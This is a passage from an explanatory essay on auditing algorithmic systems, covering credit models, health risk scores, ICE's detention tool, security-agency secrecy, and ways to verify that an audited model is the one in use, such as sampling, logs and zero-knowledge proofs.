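Each model did best on its own target and reasonably well on the others, so a developer could have defended any of them. But the share of Black patients in the top group was nearly twice as high with one target as with another.

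In a separate simulation using the original algorithm's scores, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the threshold. This raised the share of Black patients among those identified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The change is much larger than in the table partly because the simulation used patients' actual health that year, which no model could have known in advance. An auditor estimating what a new target would achieve should rely on the retrained models.

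Doctors didn't correct much of the problem. They reviewed patients who scored above the 55th percentile, and 19.2 per cent of the people enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3 per cent.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. In its data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer then tried a target that combined health with cost, keeping the same inputs and training method. This reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

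A credit auditor can copy most of this method and count how many people a new target would move above the cut-off. The auditor can't easily check whether those people would have repaid, because refused applicants have no repayment record with the lender, whereas patients outside the programme still had diagnoses and blood tests.

### Overseeing a model that is too complex to read

Obermeyer and colleagues knew what the algorithm predicted, but a financial regulator may have to rely on a short summary of a lender's model that has hundreds of inputs. Blattner and colleagues studied what that summary should contain when the regulator and the lender want different things.

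In their model, the regulator and lender interact in four steps:

1. The regulator picks a few variables, such as five items from a credit report.
2. It summarises any model the lender proposes with a linear regression, which estimates how the lender's scores vary with each of those variables.
3. It sets the value that each estimate must have.
4. The lender picks whichever model it likes best among those whose summaries match.

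The lender therefore follows the regulator's preferences in the part of the model that the summary covers, and its own preferences elsewhere. Summarizing variables that both would treat the same way serves no purpose.

One of the paper's examples has two variables, past defaults and whether the applicant has a line of credit secured on a home. The regulator and lender agree about past defaults but not about home-equity credit, which is a good sign when the economy is strong and a bad sign in a downturn. The lender cares about average results, while the regulator worries about the downturn. If past defaults account for more of the variation in scores, a general summary of the model will cover past defaults and leave the lender free to treat home-equity credit however it likes. A summary of how the model treats home-equity credit would describe the model less well but would let the regulator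 control the part in dispute.

Blattner and colleagues call such a summary an "explainer". A general explainer uses the variables that best account for the lender's predictions. A targeted explainer uses the variables that best account for the difference between the predictions the lender wants and those the regulator wants. If the regulator is concerned about a racial gap, these are the variables that best predict an applicant's race.

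They tested the idea on about 300,000 credit bureau files of people who opened a credit card in 2012, using over 200,000 borrowers for training and the rest for evaluation. The complex model had 518 variables, and the regulator could choose five for its explainer. The simulated lender approved everyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85 per cent. The gaps below are between non-minority and minority borrowers.

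| Lender's model | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) | Gap in average predicted repayment (percentage points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, unrestricted | 4.55 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, with a general explainer | 0.87 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, with a targeted explainer | 0.04 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, with only five variables | 1.79 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |

The targeted explainer reduced the approval gap from about 4.5 points to almost nothing, while prediction error rose by about 10 per cent. Forcing the lender to use a simple model that anyone could read left a larger gap and produced more error. This is a good argument against requiring simple models just to make them easier to audit.

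The approval figures overstate the case for targeting over a general explainer. The general explainer alone removed about four-fifths of the approval gap. Even with targeting, the gap in average predictions remained at 4 points, so a lender that set interest rates by score could still charge minority borrowers more. In a second test, where the regulator cared about accuracy in a downturn, both explainers reduced the mean squared error from 0.178 to 0.156, with almost no difference between them.

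The method also requires the regulator to know what the conflict is. An explainer designed to find racial gaps could easily miss a lender that favours people who pay late fees. To look for that preference, an auditor would need the variables that best predict the difference between ranking borrowers by repayment and ranking them by profit. These might include past late payments that the borrower later made up.

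The lender in the test was also simulated. Blattner and colleagues built its model themselves, and their regulator knew as much as the lender did about how borrowers behave. The researchers had no repayment data for refused applicants, so for the downturn test they assumed that everyone in a sample of 50,000 of them would default in a bad economy and repay in a good one. The results show that a well-chosen summary can work when a lender complies, but a real lender may dispute the regulator's aim or change its model halfway through the audit, and Upstart did both.

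### The monitoring of Upstart

Upstart's model uses information about applicants' education as well as their finances. In 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that this could penalise people who had attended historically Black colleges. Upstart disputed the group's findings but agreed to let Relman Colfax monitor its lending. Under the agreement, published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), Relman Colfax would assess whether the model put any legally protected group at a disadvantage, and whether a less discriminatory alternative could "maintain the Model's predictiveness".

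Relman Colfax found no evidence that any single input was acting as a close proxy for race, sex or age, though its method couldn't rule out combinations of inputs. It also found that Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90 per cent of white applicants', its threshold for investigating further. It then searched for alternative models by dropping some inputs and retuning, and compared two of them with Upstart's existing model.

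| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in Upstart's error measure | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval gap for Black applicants | Smaller | Smaller still, with approval rates at least 90% of white applicants' |
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Ability to identify borrowers who default | Same | Worse, especially among riskier applicants |

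The profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions are correct, which favours that model. Relman Colfax knew this assumption was false and found signs that all three models predicted too many defaults.

Model 2 identified defaulters as well as the existing model but scored worse on Upstart's error measure, which also covers early repayment. Model 2 may therefore have lost accuracy mainly in predicting who would repay early. If so, the fairer model is "less accurate" only if the lender's objective is to predict cash flow rather than to avoid defaults. The monitor accepted the broader objective without deciding whether Upstart could justify it, because that question was outside the scope of its analysis.

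The choice also affects who benefits. Upstart earns a fee on each accepted loan, while banks and investors bear most of the loan losses. Under either alternative, Upstart's fee income would probably have risen and its partners' expected profits fallen, although Upstart could lose later if its partners took their money elsewhere. An auditor has to ask whose profit such a platform is maximising.

Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished. Relman Colfax instead recommended that Upstart apply the same method to future versions. Upstart adopted nearly all of Relman Colfax's recommendations, but the two couldn't agree on how much loss of accuracy was acceptable in a fairer model.

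The monitor estimated that the existing model's average error could easily vary by 10 points between samples, and proposed accepting any fairer model whose average error fell within that range. Upstart compared the existing model with a fairer one on the same data, and argued that the monitor's approach would make its predictions unacceptably worse. It said its business depended on accurate predictions because its investors were highly sensitive to accuracy.

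Upstart's comparison is the better test of whether one model is more accurate. The monitor's range depends partly on the amount of test data, and would have been about 5 points with as many test samples as Upstart used. But a real difference can still be too small to matter. In one experiment, the monitor trained a baseline and a fairer alternative on older loans. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on later ones. The experiment used a simplified version of Upstart's model, and some information from the later loans had influenced the choice of inputs, so the result is suggestive at best.

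I'm inclined to settle this by agreeing in advance on the largest loss of profit or rise in defaults that a fairer model is allowed to cause. Relman Colfax warned that if an alternative must match the existing model exactly, lenders will rarely adopt one, and the testing risks becoming "window-dressing". For personal loans, the pressure to adopt a fairer model has weakened further since the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B.

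### New York's Apple Card inquiry

In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's partner, Goldman Sachs, made the lending decisions. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated and published its findings in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021).

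The department read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It found no unlawful discrimination. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results, and the bank could explain the decision behind every complaint the department asked about. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit histories, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

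The department did criticise the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. US law required the bank to give reasons for refusing an application but not for offering a low limit. Customers also had to wait six months to appeal, a rule the bank dropped after the complaints became public.

This is strong evidence that the bank did not treat similar men and women differently, but much weaker evidence about the bank's objective. A regression that compares applicants with equivalent credit characteristics cannot test whether those characteristics are the right ones to use. If having a mortgage in one's own name raises a person's limit, and husbands are more often named on mortgages, the regression can show no difference between equivalent applicants even though women get lower limits overall. Relman Colfax measured Upstart's approval gaps without adjusting for creditworthiness because even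 a legitimate criterion might have a less harmful substitute.

An audit of Apple Card's objective would also examine what the bank's model predicted and how its rule turned that prediction into a credit limit. A bank could treat men and women identically while setting everyone's limit to maximise the interest they pay. The CFPB later ordered Goldman Sachs to pay $19.8 million to customers and a $45 million penalty over the card, but the CFPB's *Goldman Sachs Bank USA* says that case concerned misleading customers about interest-free instalments and refunds.

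## Auditing security and enforcement systems

Banks have to give rejected applicants a reason, and anyone with an account can see what their feed shows them, but security agencies rarely give people a reason or show them a system's output. A traveller whom border officers take aside may never learn that a score was the cause, and a person in immigration detention may get only a form stating that the agency has decided to hold them. People who don't know that a system was used to assess them can't challenge it, so auditors hear fewer of the complaints that set off inquiries like New York's into Apple Card.

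Agencies often classify their criteria or withhold them as law-enforcement-sensitive information. They also write the rules, supply the data and review their own officers' decisions. An agency that detains people needlessly may never get any sign that it was wrong, whereas a lender with a bad model eventually loses money.

Like lenders, security agencies see only some of the outcomes. Suppose customs officers search 100 travellers whom a system has flagged and find 10 smugglers. If they never search anyone else, they can't tell whether the system does better than picking people at random. Similarly, nobody can find out whether a detained person would have turned up for a hearing, so the more people an agency detains, the less evidence it has about whether it needed to detain them. Customs officers could search a small random sample, but few agencies would release people at random, so an auditor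 of detention has to rely on outcomes for the people whom officers or judges chose to release.

### ICE's Risk Classification Assessment

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a program called the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) to recommend whether to detain people facing deportation. Evans and Koulish were the first to obtain and publish its rules, in *Manipulating Risk* (2020). The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, developed the tool in 2011. ICE was using it nationwide by the end of January 2013, and it has since guided decisions about 350,000 to 450,000 people a year.

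Immigration detention is civil, so the government may not use it as punishment. The Supreme Court has accepted detention as a way to stop people absconding or endangering others, and officials presented the RCA as a way to limit it to people who might do either. ICE's director told Congress in 2013 that the tool would also "improve transparency and uniformity". But a 2012 internal guide for staff states that it "was developed to better support ICE immigration enforcement priorities".

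The RCA scores criminal history and signs that a person might abscond separately, and turns each total into a low, medium or high risk level. The two levels together produce one of four results: release, detention with the chance to leave on bond (a payment of at least $1,500), detention without bond, or no recommendation. A supervisor makes the final decision in every case but has to explain any disagreement with the tool.

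The scores make little difference for many people because the law requires ICE to detain them. American Immigration Council's *ICE's Computerized Detention Decision-Maker Can't Work Because of Mandatory Detention Laws* describes research arguing that these laws stop the tool from working "in a majority of cases". The laws are a good reason not to blame the software for all of ICE's detentions, but they don't explain why ICE kept changing what the tool recommended for everyone else.

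The two risks have three levels each, which makes nine combinations. The table shows how many combinations led to each result for people whom ICE was free to release.

| Result | 2012–2013 | 2014 | From February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release, or leave it to a supervisor | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Detain with bond | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Detain without bond | 0 | 2 | 5 |

ICE removed the bond option in February 2015, under President Obama. On 5 June 2017, under President Trump, it removed the release option as well. From then on, the tool could only recommend detention without bond or leave the decision to a supervisor, even for someone it rated as low risk on both counts.

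The public learned of the 2017 change a year later, when Reuters reported it. In a statement quoted in Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention* (2018), the agency said it had removed the option so that its processes would "better align" with Trump's executive order on immigration enforcement, which called for an end to "catch and release". This explanation is about policy and includes no new evidence about who absconds.

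ICE spokesman Matthew Bourke added that officers still made every final decision and that the tool could still make recommendations about bond, according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. But the rules that Evans and Koulish obtained show that ICE had dropped the bond recommendation in 2015, and in 2022 ICE agreed to tell its New York officers that the tool could recommend neither bond nor release.

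### How outsiders got the records

Koulish and a colleague first asked for RCA records in 2011. In 2014 they and three other academics, including Evans, filed five more requests under the Freedom of Information Act, each about a different part of the system. DHS replied that it had no records describing the risk scoring, although it had promoted the tool to Congress and the press. The academics sued in February 2016 and settled on 19 January 2017, the day before Trump took office. They eventually received more than 1,700 pages, summary results for 1.4 million assessments, and detailed results for 2,500.

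Other auditors could copy one term of the settlement, which required DHS to certify that it had found and released every record in certain categories. As Evans and Koulish explain, this meant that if a document in those categories was missing, it didn't exist. The categories included guidance on when supervisors could overrule the tool. Evans and Koulish also asked for the evidence behind the tool's risk factors and weights, and received nothing that showed where the scoring came from. The certification doesn't seem to have covered that evidence, so its absence is a weaker sign that ICE had never tested the scoring.

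The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) filed its own request in July 2018, a month after the Reuters report, and sued in December after hearing almost nothing. It got spreadsheets covering more than 20,000 decisions by ICE's New York office. This data showed what officers did with the tool, adding to the academics' documents on how it worked.

### Enforcement priorities scored as risk

Evans and Koulish conclude that the RCA followed enforcement policy more than risk. Their evidence begins with how often supervisors overruled the tool, a rate that ICE watched closely. In February 2013, supervisors overruled it in a quarter of cases. Some offices, for example, never offered bond to anyone with a drink-driving record, whatever the tool recommended.

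In January 2014, ICE changed the scoring to match "the actual Detain/Release decisions" its staff were making, rather than checking whether the supervisors were right. It told field offices to expect fewer disagreements. A recent conviction for drug possession went from two points to four, while the highest score that counted as low risk fell from four to three. Someone whose only offence was possession therefore moved from low to medium risk. Nothing in the records suggests that such people had been committing new crimes after release.

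In effect, ICE was adjusting the tool to predict what its supervisors would do. *The Human Factor* (Koulish et al., 2019) supports this reading, using data on 1.4 million cases to argue that officers' preferences explain changes to the tool.

The 2015 revision replaced most of the flight-risk score. Anyone who had entered the country without authorisation after 1 January 2014 got 14 points, and a total of 9 or more counted as high risk. Community ties could subtract at most 6 points, so a recent arrival with every possible tie would still score 8, at the top of the medium band. Earlier arrivals got no points for their date of entry. The tool also stopped counting a history of absconding.

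The date came from the Obama administration's new enforcement priorities, which put recent arrivals near the top. ICE's guide to the revision listed each priority beside the recommendation the tool would typically give. According to the guide, people who weren't a priority "will receive low safety and low flight risk scores". ICE could predict the risk levels from the policy because it had designed the scores to produce them.

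Another clue is that the RCA scored drink-driving in two ways. A drink-driving charge added seven points, as many as intentional homicide, to the score that helped decide whether to detain someone. But when the RCA recommended how much security each detainee needed, it treated drink-driving as a low-severity offence worth two points. If seven points had been ICE's honest estimate of the danger, it would presumably have used the same number for both.

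Evans and Koulish are not neutral, since they sued DHS for the records, Evans runs a legal clinic for immigrants, and their article supports calls to dismantle immigration detention. Some of the changes they describe were also lenient, such as ICE's decision in 2015 to stop giving points for most traffic offences. Still, their main claim rests on ICE's own documents and doesn't depend on the priorities being bad. An agency can reasonably decide to concentrate on recent arrivals, but calling them a high flight risk is misleading, particularly to a supervisor who sees the risk level on a screen and doesn't have to open the factors behind it.

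### What the 2017 change did

The NYCLU gave its spreadsheets to David Hausman, a former American Civil Liberties Union lawyer who was then completing a doctorate at Stanford. In *Declaration of David Hausman* (2020), he calculated how often the New York office detained people without bond.

| Year | All cases | People rated low risk on both counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 60% | 44% |
| 2014 | 60% | 35% |
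| 2015 | 92% | 76% |
| 2016 | 94% | 58% |
| 2017 | 97% | 85% |
| 2018 | 99% | 97% |
| 2019 (to September) | 98% | 96% |

The biggest rise across all cases came in 2015, although press coverage concentrated on 2017. It's hard to know how much of that rise the software caused, because ICE removed bond, rewrote the flight-risk score and changed its enforcement priorities at about the same time. The number of cases in New York also fell by half, so the office was probably detaining a different mix of people. Outright releases dropped from 26 to 6 per cent of cases, although the tool could still recommend release.

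An auditor using figures like these needs to distinguish the tool's recommendations from the officers' decisions. The Intercept reported that before June 2017 the algorithm had recommended detention without bond for 53 per cent of low-risk people. In Hausman's declaration, however, 53 per cent is the share whom ICE detained without bond. The tool had recommended release for 69 per cent of them.

*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) used the exact date of the 2017 change to isolate its effect. The kinds of people ICE arrests, the pressure on its officers and the space in its jails usually change gradually. People processed just before 5 June should therefore have been much like those processed just after, except that a different version of the tool assessed them. If releases dropped suddenly on that date, the new version is the most likely cause. Trump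 had signed the executive order in January, so any direct effect it had on officers should have started months earlier. The method would fail if ICE had made some other important change on the same day.

Releases, including releases on bond, fell from about 10 per cent of decisions to about 5 per cent. This is a large effect for people who would otherwise have gone home, but it is smaller than some reports implied. Above the Law's *ICE Rigged Its Vetting Tool to Make Sure It Can Always Keep* (2018) blamed the change for tripling detentions, but by these figures the share of people detained rose only from about 90 to about 95 per cent. The tripling, according to Evans and Koulish, was in the detention rate of people with no criminal history.

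Hausman found that before the change, officers overrode well over half of the tool's recommendations to release someone and almost none of its recommendations to detain. Once the tool was recommending detention in more than nine cases out of ten, officers disagreed with it only slightly more often, and supervisors became more likely to overrule those who did.

By contrast, judges who used similar tools to set bail overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain in one study that Hausman cites. This may be partly because judges are independent, while ICE officers answer to supervisors. An officer must also justify in writing any decision to release someone against the tool's advice. The tool's advice therefore had the most influence when it agreed with what the agency already tended to do.

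The study can't show which part of the update mattered most, because ICE changed the flight-risk scores on the same day that it made the tool refer about two-thirds fewer cases to supervisors. The data also lacked details like race and nationality, so Hausman couldn't check whether the update affected some groups more than others.

### The New York lawsuit

In February 2020 the NYCLU and The Bronx Defenders, a legal aid organisation, sued on behalf of people detained by ICE's New York office. They argued that the office had a "no-release policy", although federal law required it to consider each person individually. On 31 March 2020 a judge ordered the office to stop applying the policy while the case continued.

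The two sides settled in March 2022. Under the *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2022), ICE admitted no wrongdoing and did not have to change the tool. It promised that for three years its New York office would assess people individually and remind officers that they could always consider release and bond. It also agreed to send the plaintiffs' lawyers the RCA's scores, recommendations and final decisions every quarter, and to tell them if it removed any of those fields from the tool.

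The reminder had little effect. On 7 August 2025 the judge, Alvin Hellerstein, ruled that ICE was violating the settlement. Newsday reports the figures that he cited:

| Period | Released | Given a bond |
|---|---|---|
| January 2013 to June 2017 | 16% | 13% |
| June 2017 to September 2019 | Under 2% | 0.1% |
| March 2022 to February 2025 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Most of the last period fell under President Biden, so the practice outlasted the administration that removed the release option. The decline may be steeper than the table shows, because the figures up to 2019 include people whom the law required ICE to detain, while the settlement's reports cover only people ICE could have released.

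The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* reports that the judge ordered ICE to agree on a compliance plan with the plaintiffs and extended the monitoring by one day for each day ICE failed to comply. Anne Venhuizen, one of the lawyers, told City Limits that "what compliance looks like isn't clear". The settlement guarantees each person a genuine assessment but no particular result, and it bars the court from reviewing individual decisions. The plaintiffs could prove a violation only from the overall pattern of decisions, which they could see because ICE had to keep sending them the data.

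Restoring the release option in ICE's software might have only a limited effect, because officers used to override most release recommendations and could do so again.

### A Dutch fraud model and a Chicago police list

SyRI, a Dutch government system, combined personal records from several agencies to pick out people worth investigating for benefit, tax or labour fraud. The government refused to disclose its risk model, arguing that people could adjust their behaviour if they knew its criteria. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because neither the public nor the court could check how the model worked. The government did not appeal, and it stopped using SyRI. The case shows that an agency can lose a system by keeping its model secret, but the court did not establish what the model selected for.

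The Chicago police's Strategic Subject List scored people on their risk of being involved in a shooting, as attacker or victim. Combining the two in one target variable is awkward because likely victims need protection, while likely attackers may need watching. RAND Corporation researchers who evaluated an early version in 2016 found that people on the list were no less likely to be shot than similar people who weren't on it, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The list was apparently more useful for finding suspects than for preventing violence. The police dropped it in late 2019, and in January 2020 the city's inspector general criticised its unreliable scores and its reliance on arrests that hadn't led to convictions.

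### Who can inspect a secret system

| Route | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors general | They can question staff and read internal records | They can recommend changes but not order them |
| Auditors with security clearance | They can examine classified criteria | They may be unable to publish what they find |
| Courts sitting in private | They can compel disclosure and stop a practice | The person affected may not see the evidence |
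| Parliamentary committees | They can question officials and influence budgets | They rely heavily on what the agency tells them |
| Public registers | Anyone can learn that a system exists | Agencies can keep entries vague, and security systems are often exempt |

Several of these bodies looked at the RCA before any journalist did. In February 2015 DHS's inspector general called it "not effective in determining which aliens to release" and reported that it had recommended release in only 0.6 per cent of cases by December 2013. The report did not stop ICE from removing the bond option the month it came out, or the release option two years later.

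The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also asked about the tool. Officials told it that some field offices automatically detained people arrested for drink-driving while others set a standard bond of $25,000, and that supervisors might therefore have to keep overruling the tool's recommendations. This account was much franker than the one ICE's director gave Congress, but the public could read it only after Evans and Koulish sued for the records.

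The courts achieved the most, because they could compel ICE to produce data and hold it to its promises. But the quarterly reports go to the plaintiffs' lawyers under a protective order that restricts what the lawyers can share. National security cases can involve even more secrecy. In British closed hearings, a lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret evidence on the affected person's behalf but usually can't discuss it with them afterwards. The advocate can challenge the logic of a score but can't easily ask the person whether the facts behind it are true.

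Public registers are currently least useful to auditors of security systems. The EU's AI Act will require many high-risk systems to be listed in a public database, but systems for policing, migration and border control will go into a restricted section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can access.

For most systems, I would start with an inspector general or a cleared auditor, who can compare the specification with the agency's stated purpose. They must report their findings to somebody with the power to act on them. The RCA's history suggests this should be a court or a legislature, since the agency ignored the criticism.

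### What agencies could safely publish

Agencies have a serious case for some secrecy. People could avoid a pattern that they know screeners look for, telling someone that they are on a watchlist may warn them about an investigation, and disclosing a very specific criterion can reveal the informant or intercepted message behind it. These arguments apply to particular patterns, names and sources, but they are much weaker for the facts that would have exposed the changes to the RCA.

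| Fact | Would publishing it help people evade the system? |
|---|---|
| What the score is supposed to predict, and whether anyone has tested it | No |
| Which recommendations the system can give | No |
| When the agency changed the rules, and why | Rarely, if it leaves out operational details |
| How often officers follow each recommendation | No |
| The points for each factor | Sometimes, if people can hide or fake the factor |
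| Search patterns, names on a list and intelligence sources | Often |

ICE could have disclosed that its tool had stopped recommending release without helping anyone escape detention. Publishing the tool's point values would have been riskier. Under the 2015 rules, an unauthorised entry after 1 January 2014 added 14 points to the flight-risk score, but an unknown date of entry added only one. If ICE had published those numbers, recent arrivals would have had a strong reason not to say when they arrived. ICE could reasonably have shown them only to a cleared auditor, who might then have asked why the date of entry added so many points when a history of absconding added none.

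## Checking that the audit describes the live system

An audit can accurately describe the system the auditor saw but not the one people use. The company may have handed over an old version or a test copy, or it may have changed the live system since. If the company knows that someone is testing the system, it can also make the system behave differently during the test.

Even honest companies change their systems often. Upstart replaced its lending model before its monitor had finished analysing the old one, and X changed several ranking weights between August and December 2026. The accounting firm EY spent seven months in 2024 collecting evidence for its first audit of YouTube under the DSA. A feed that changed at the pace Meta reports for Instagram would go through more than 300 model launches in that time. In the report, which Google published as *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024),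 EY warns that digital services change quickly and that its findings may not hold for later periods.

### Samples, logs and dates

An auditor can test whether the audited model is the live one by picking real decisions at random, without warning the company, and running the same inputs through the audited model. Suppose 2 per cent of a lender's decisions come from a different model that gives different answers. The chance that a random sample of 150 decisions contains none of them is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent. An auditor who finds no mismatches can therefore be fairly confident that such a model makes less than about 2 per cent of the decisions.

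The same sample provides much weaker evidence about small groups. If the lender uses the other model only in a region with 1 per cent of its applicants, there is more than a one-in-five chance that the sample will miss that region entirely. The auditor should therefore draw a separate sample for each region or type of customer that matters.

This test needs production logs that record the inputs as they were at the time. For a feed, the logs should include the predictions, the weights in force and any labels that a language model supplied. Some mismatches will have innocent causes, such as an experiment that gave a few users different weights, so the auditor also needs the experiment records. Because the company keeps the logs, it's worth comparing them with records that other people hold, such as refusal letters or recordings of users' feeds. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the customer's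 own documents were enough to show that the score she received didn't fit the refusal.

Every finding should include a date and a version. Bekavac and Mayer tied their claims about X to a single copy of its code, which the public archive Software Heritage keeps permanently, so anyone can check their reading of the code. But outsiders can't confirm that published code is the code a company runs, and X's release still contained old code that its feed no longer used.

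The auditor also has to decide how long a mismatch must last before it counts. According to Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), EY's second round of audits failed a control if it worked for less than 95 per cent of the year or had an error rate above 5 per cent. A control could therefore stop working for 18 days, including the last two weeks of an election campaign, and still meet this threshold. EY could also treat a shorter failure as material because of its nature, and an auditor of a feed should say in advance which failures would qualify.

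Engineers who maintain a system are most likely to notice that the auditor has seen the wrong version. They need a way to reach the auditor without going through their managers, a confidentiality agreement that allows it, and protection from being sacked for it. Otherwise the discrepancy may come out years later or never. The public learned Facebook's weights only because Frances Haugen disclosed internal documents. Lawsuits can also reveal internal records. *Measuring Risk 2* (2026), from KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, compares what Snap and YouTube told the EU about their risks with internal documents from US court cases.

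### Proving which model ran

Cryptography can replace some of the trust that these checks require. It starts with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one digit in the file changes the whole string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. A lender could use this in four steps:

1. The lender puts its trained model, weights and cut-offs in one file, adds a long random number, and publishes the file's hash with the date. This commits the lender to that file.
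2. The auditor examines the file in a secure room, computes its hash and confirms that it matches the published one.
3. Months later, the auditor picks a real decision. The lender produces a proof of the statement "A file with the published hash, given this applicant's data, produces a score of 640."
4. The auditor runs a short check that a false statement has almost no chance of passing. The check reveals nothing else about the file, so the lender could let customers or even rivals run it.

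The random number stops people from guessing the contents. If the file held only a reply weight between 0 and 100 with one decimal place, an outsider could hash all 1,001 possibilities and see which one matched.

The proof in the third step is a zero-knowledge proof. In many versions, the lender encodes its calculation in polynomials, which are formulas like 3x² + 2x + 5 but with perhaps a million terms. If every step of the calculation is right, the polynomials satisfy a certain equation. If any step is wrong, the two sides of the equation are different polynomials, and two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million values of x. Checking the equation at one value chosen at random from about 10⁷⁶ will therefore almost certainly expose the error. The lender also mixes in random numbers so that its answer at that value reveals nothing about the model.

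*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) designs an audit of this kind for a bank that scores credit risk with a neural network. The bank declares an approved model, and the auditing firm records a score as compliant only if a proof shows that the declared model produced it. The design uses a type of proof that is smaller and faster to check, but that a future quantum computer might break. That risk is reasonable for a one-off inquiry, since the evidence probably won't matter for more than five to ten years.

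The computation a proof requires depends on the size of the model and on what the proof covers. *ZKPROV* (2025) took 0.84 seconds to prove that an 8-billion-parameter language model was trained on a particular approved dataset, and less than 1.5 seconds for two or three datasets. These times don't apply to credit scores or feeds, because proving every step of a model's calculation is a different and usually much larger job. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes such proofs as still requiring too much computation for language models with tens of billions of parameters. Most credit models are far smaller, so proofs for them should require much less.

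A company with a large feed could avoid most of the computation a proof requires by proving only the last step, which combines the model's predictions into a score. X's ranker is a big neural network, but combining its predictions takes only about sixty multiplications, some addition and a few adjustments. A proof of that step would take very little computation and would show that the committed weights produced the score. It wouldn't show where the predictions came from, but an auditor of the objective most needs to verify the weights.

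Secure hardware is a faster alternative for large models. The company runs the model inside a sealed part of a processor, which signs a record of the program and model it ran. The auditor then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the mathematics.

None of these methods shows why the company chose the model. If a lender commits to a model that favours people who are likely to pay late fees, every proof will still pass. A proof doesn't check whether the applicant's data is accurate, so false data will produce a wrong score with a valid proof. It also doesn't cover what staff do with the score.

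*zkLLMPoT* (2026) comes closer to checking the objective. The developer commits to a language model's parameters, names a training objective and proves the objective's value on a chosen set of texts. An auditor could use the same idea to confirm that a credit model predicts missed payments well, without seeing its parameters. But a model built to find customers who pay late fees might also predict missed payments well, so the result wouldn't show what the lender was aiming for.

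Regulators also want to know how an organisation manages its models, which a calculation can't show. *ZK-SR117* (2026), a design for US bank supervision, points out that general proof systems establish a property of a model, while bank examiners check a specific list of controls. Banks currently supply evidence of those controls as documents, and they will have to keep using documents for most questions about purpose.

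### What auditors checked under the DSA

The DSA's yearly audits mostly rely on methods that accountants developed for financial records, such as inspecting documents, interviewing managers and watching a procedure work once. *Beyond the Checkbox* analysed the first reports on four platforms, published in late 2024. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok.

| Platform | Users' control over recommendations | Identifying minors |
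|---|---|---|
| YouTube | EY compared recommendations before and after changing the options, and concluded that the options had an influence | EY reported that YouTube's sorting of minors and adults was reasonably accurate, without giving figures |
| Facebook and Instagram | EY confirmed that the options existed and were easy to reach | EY accepted the age that users had given |
| TikTok | KPMG couldn't get enough evidence to assess every change to the recommender during the period | KPMG gave no opinion on the general duty to protect minors, because the European Commission was investigating |

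EY's reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical in their methods and conclusions, although the two platforms have different users. Meta owns both platforms, and they may share some controls, so the similarity doesn't prove that EY was careless. But two feeds with the same settings menu can behave differently if their rankers differ, and an auditor who inspects only the menu won't notice.

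A platform can offer an option that doesn't work. Daniel Holznagel gives an example from Facebook and Instagram in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). The DSA requires very large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't use profiling. Both platforms offered one, but campaigners had complained that the choice didn't last. EY's audit didn't mention this as a problem. EY could have tested it by choosing the option, using the app for a week and checking which feed appeared.

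EY went further with YouTube by inspecting documentation and code, as well as changing the options and looking at the results. It found that the recommender's main parameters matched the ones YouTube discloses to the public. This check is close to what an audit of the objective needs, since it compares a public statement with the system itself, but it doesn't show how much each parameter counts or how much the options change the feed. EY also stated that it gave no opinion or assurance about how YouTube designs, runs or monitors its algorithms.

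EY explained that it had examined only some of the algorithms and that algorithms may not consistently work as intended. Holznagel calls the statement a "white flag" and argues that if a system may not work as intended, that is a reason to test it. EY did state that it had enough evidence for the opinions it gave. *Beyond the Checkbox* also covers only the public versions of the reports, so the confidential parts may describe more thorough tests.

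Another weakness is that the companies largely define what they have to achieve. Google's management was responsible for interpreting the law and setting benchmarks for YouTube, and EY's contract with Meta stated that EY would give no legal opinions. The DSA bans platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. Facebook and Instagram applied this to users who said they were under 18. A 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 therefore counted as an adult, and the audit could not detect the error.

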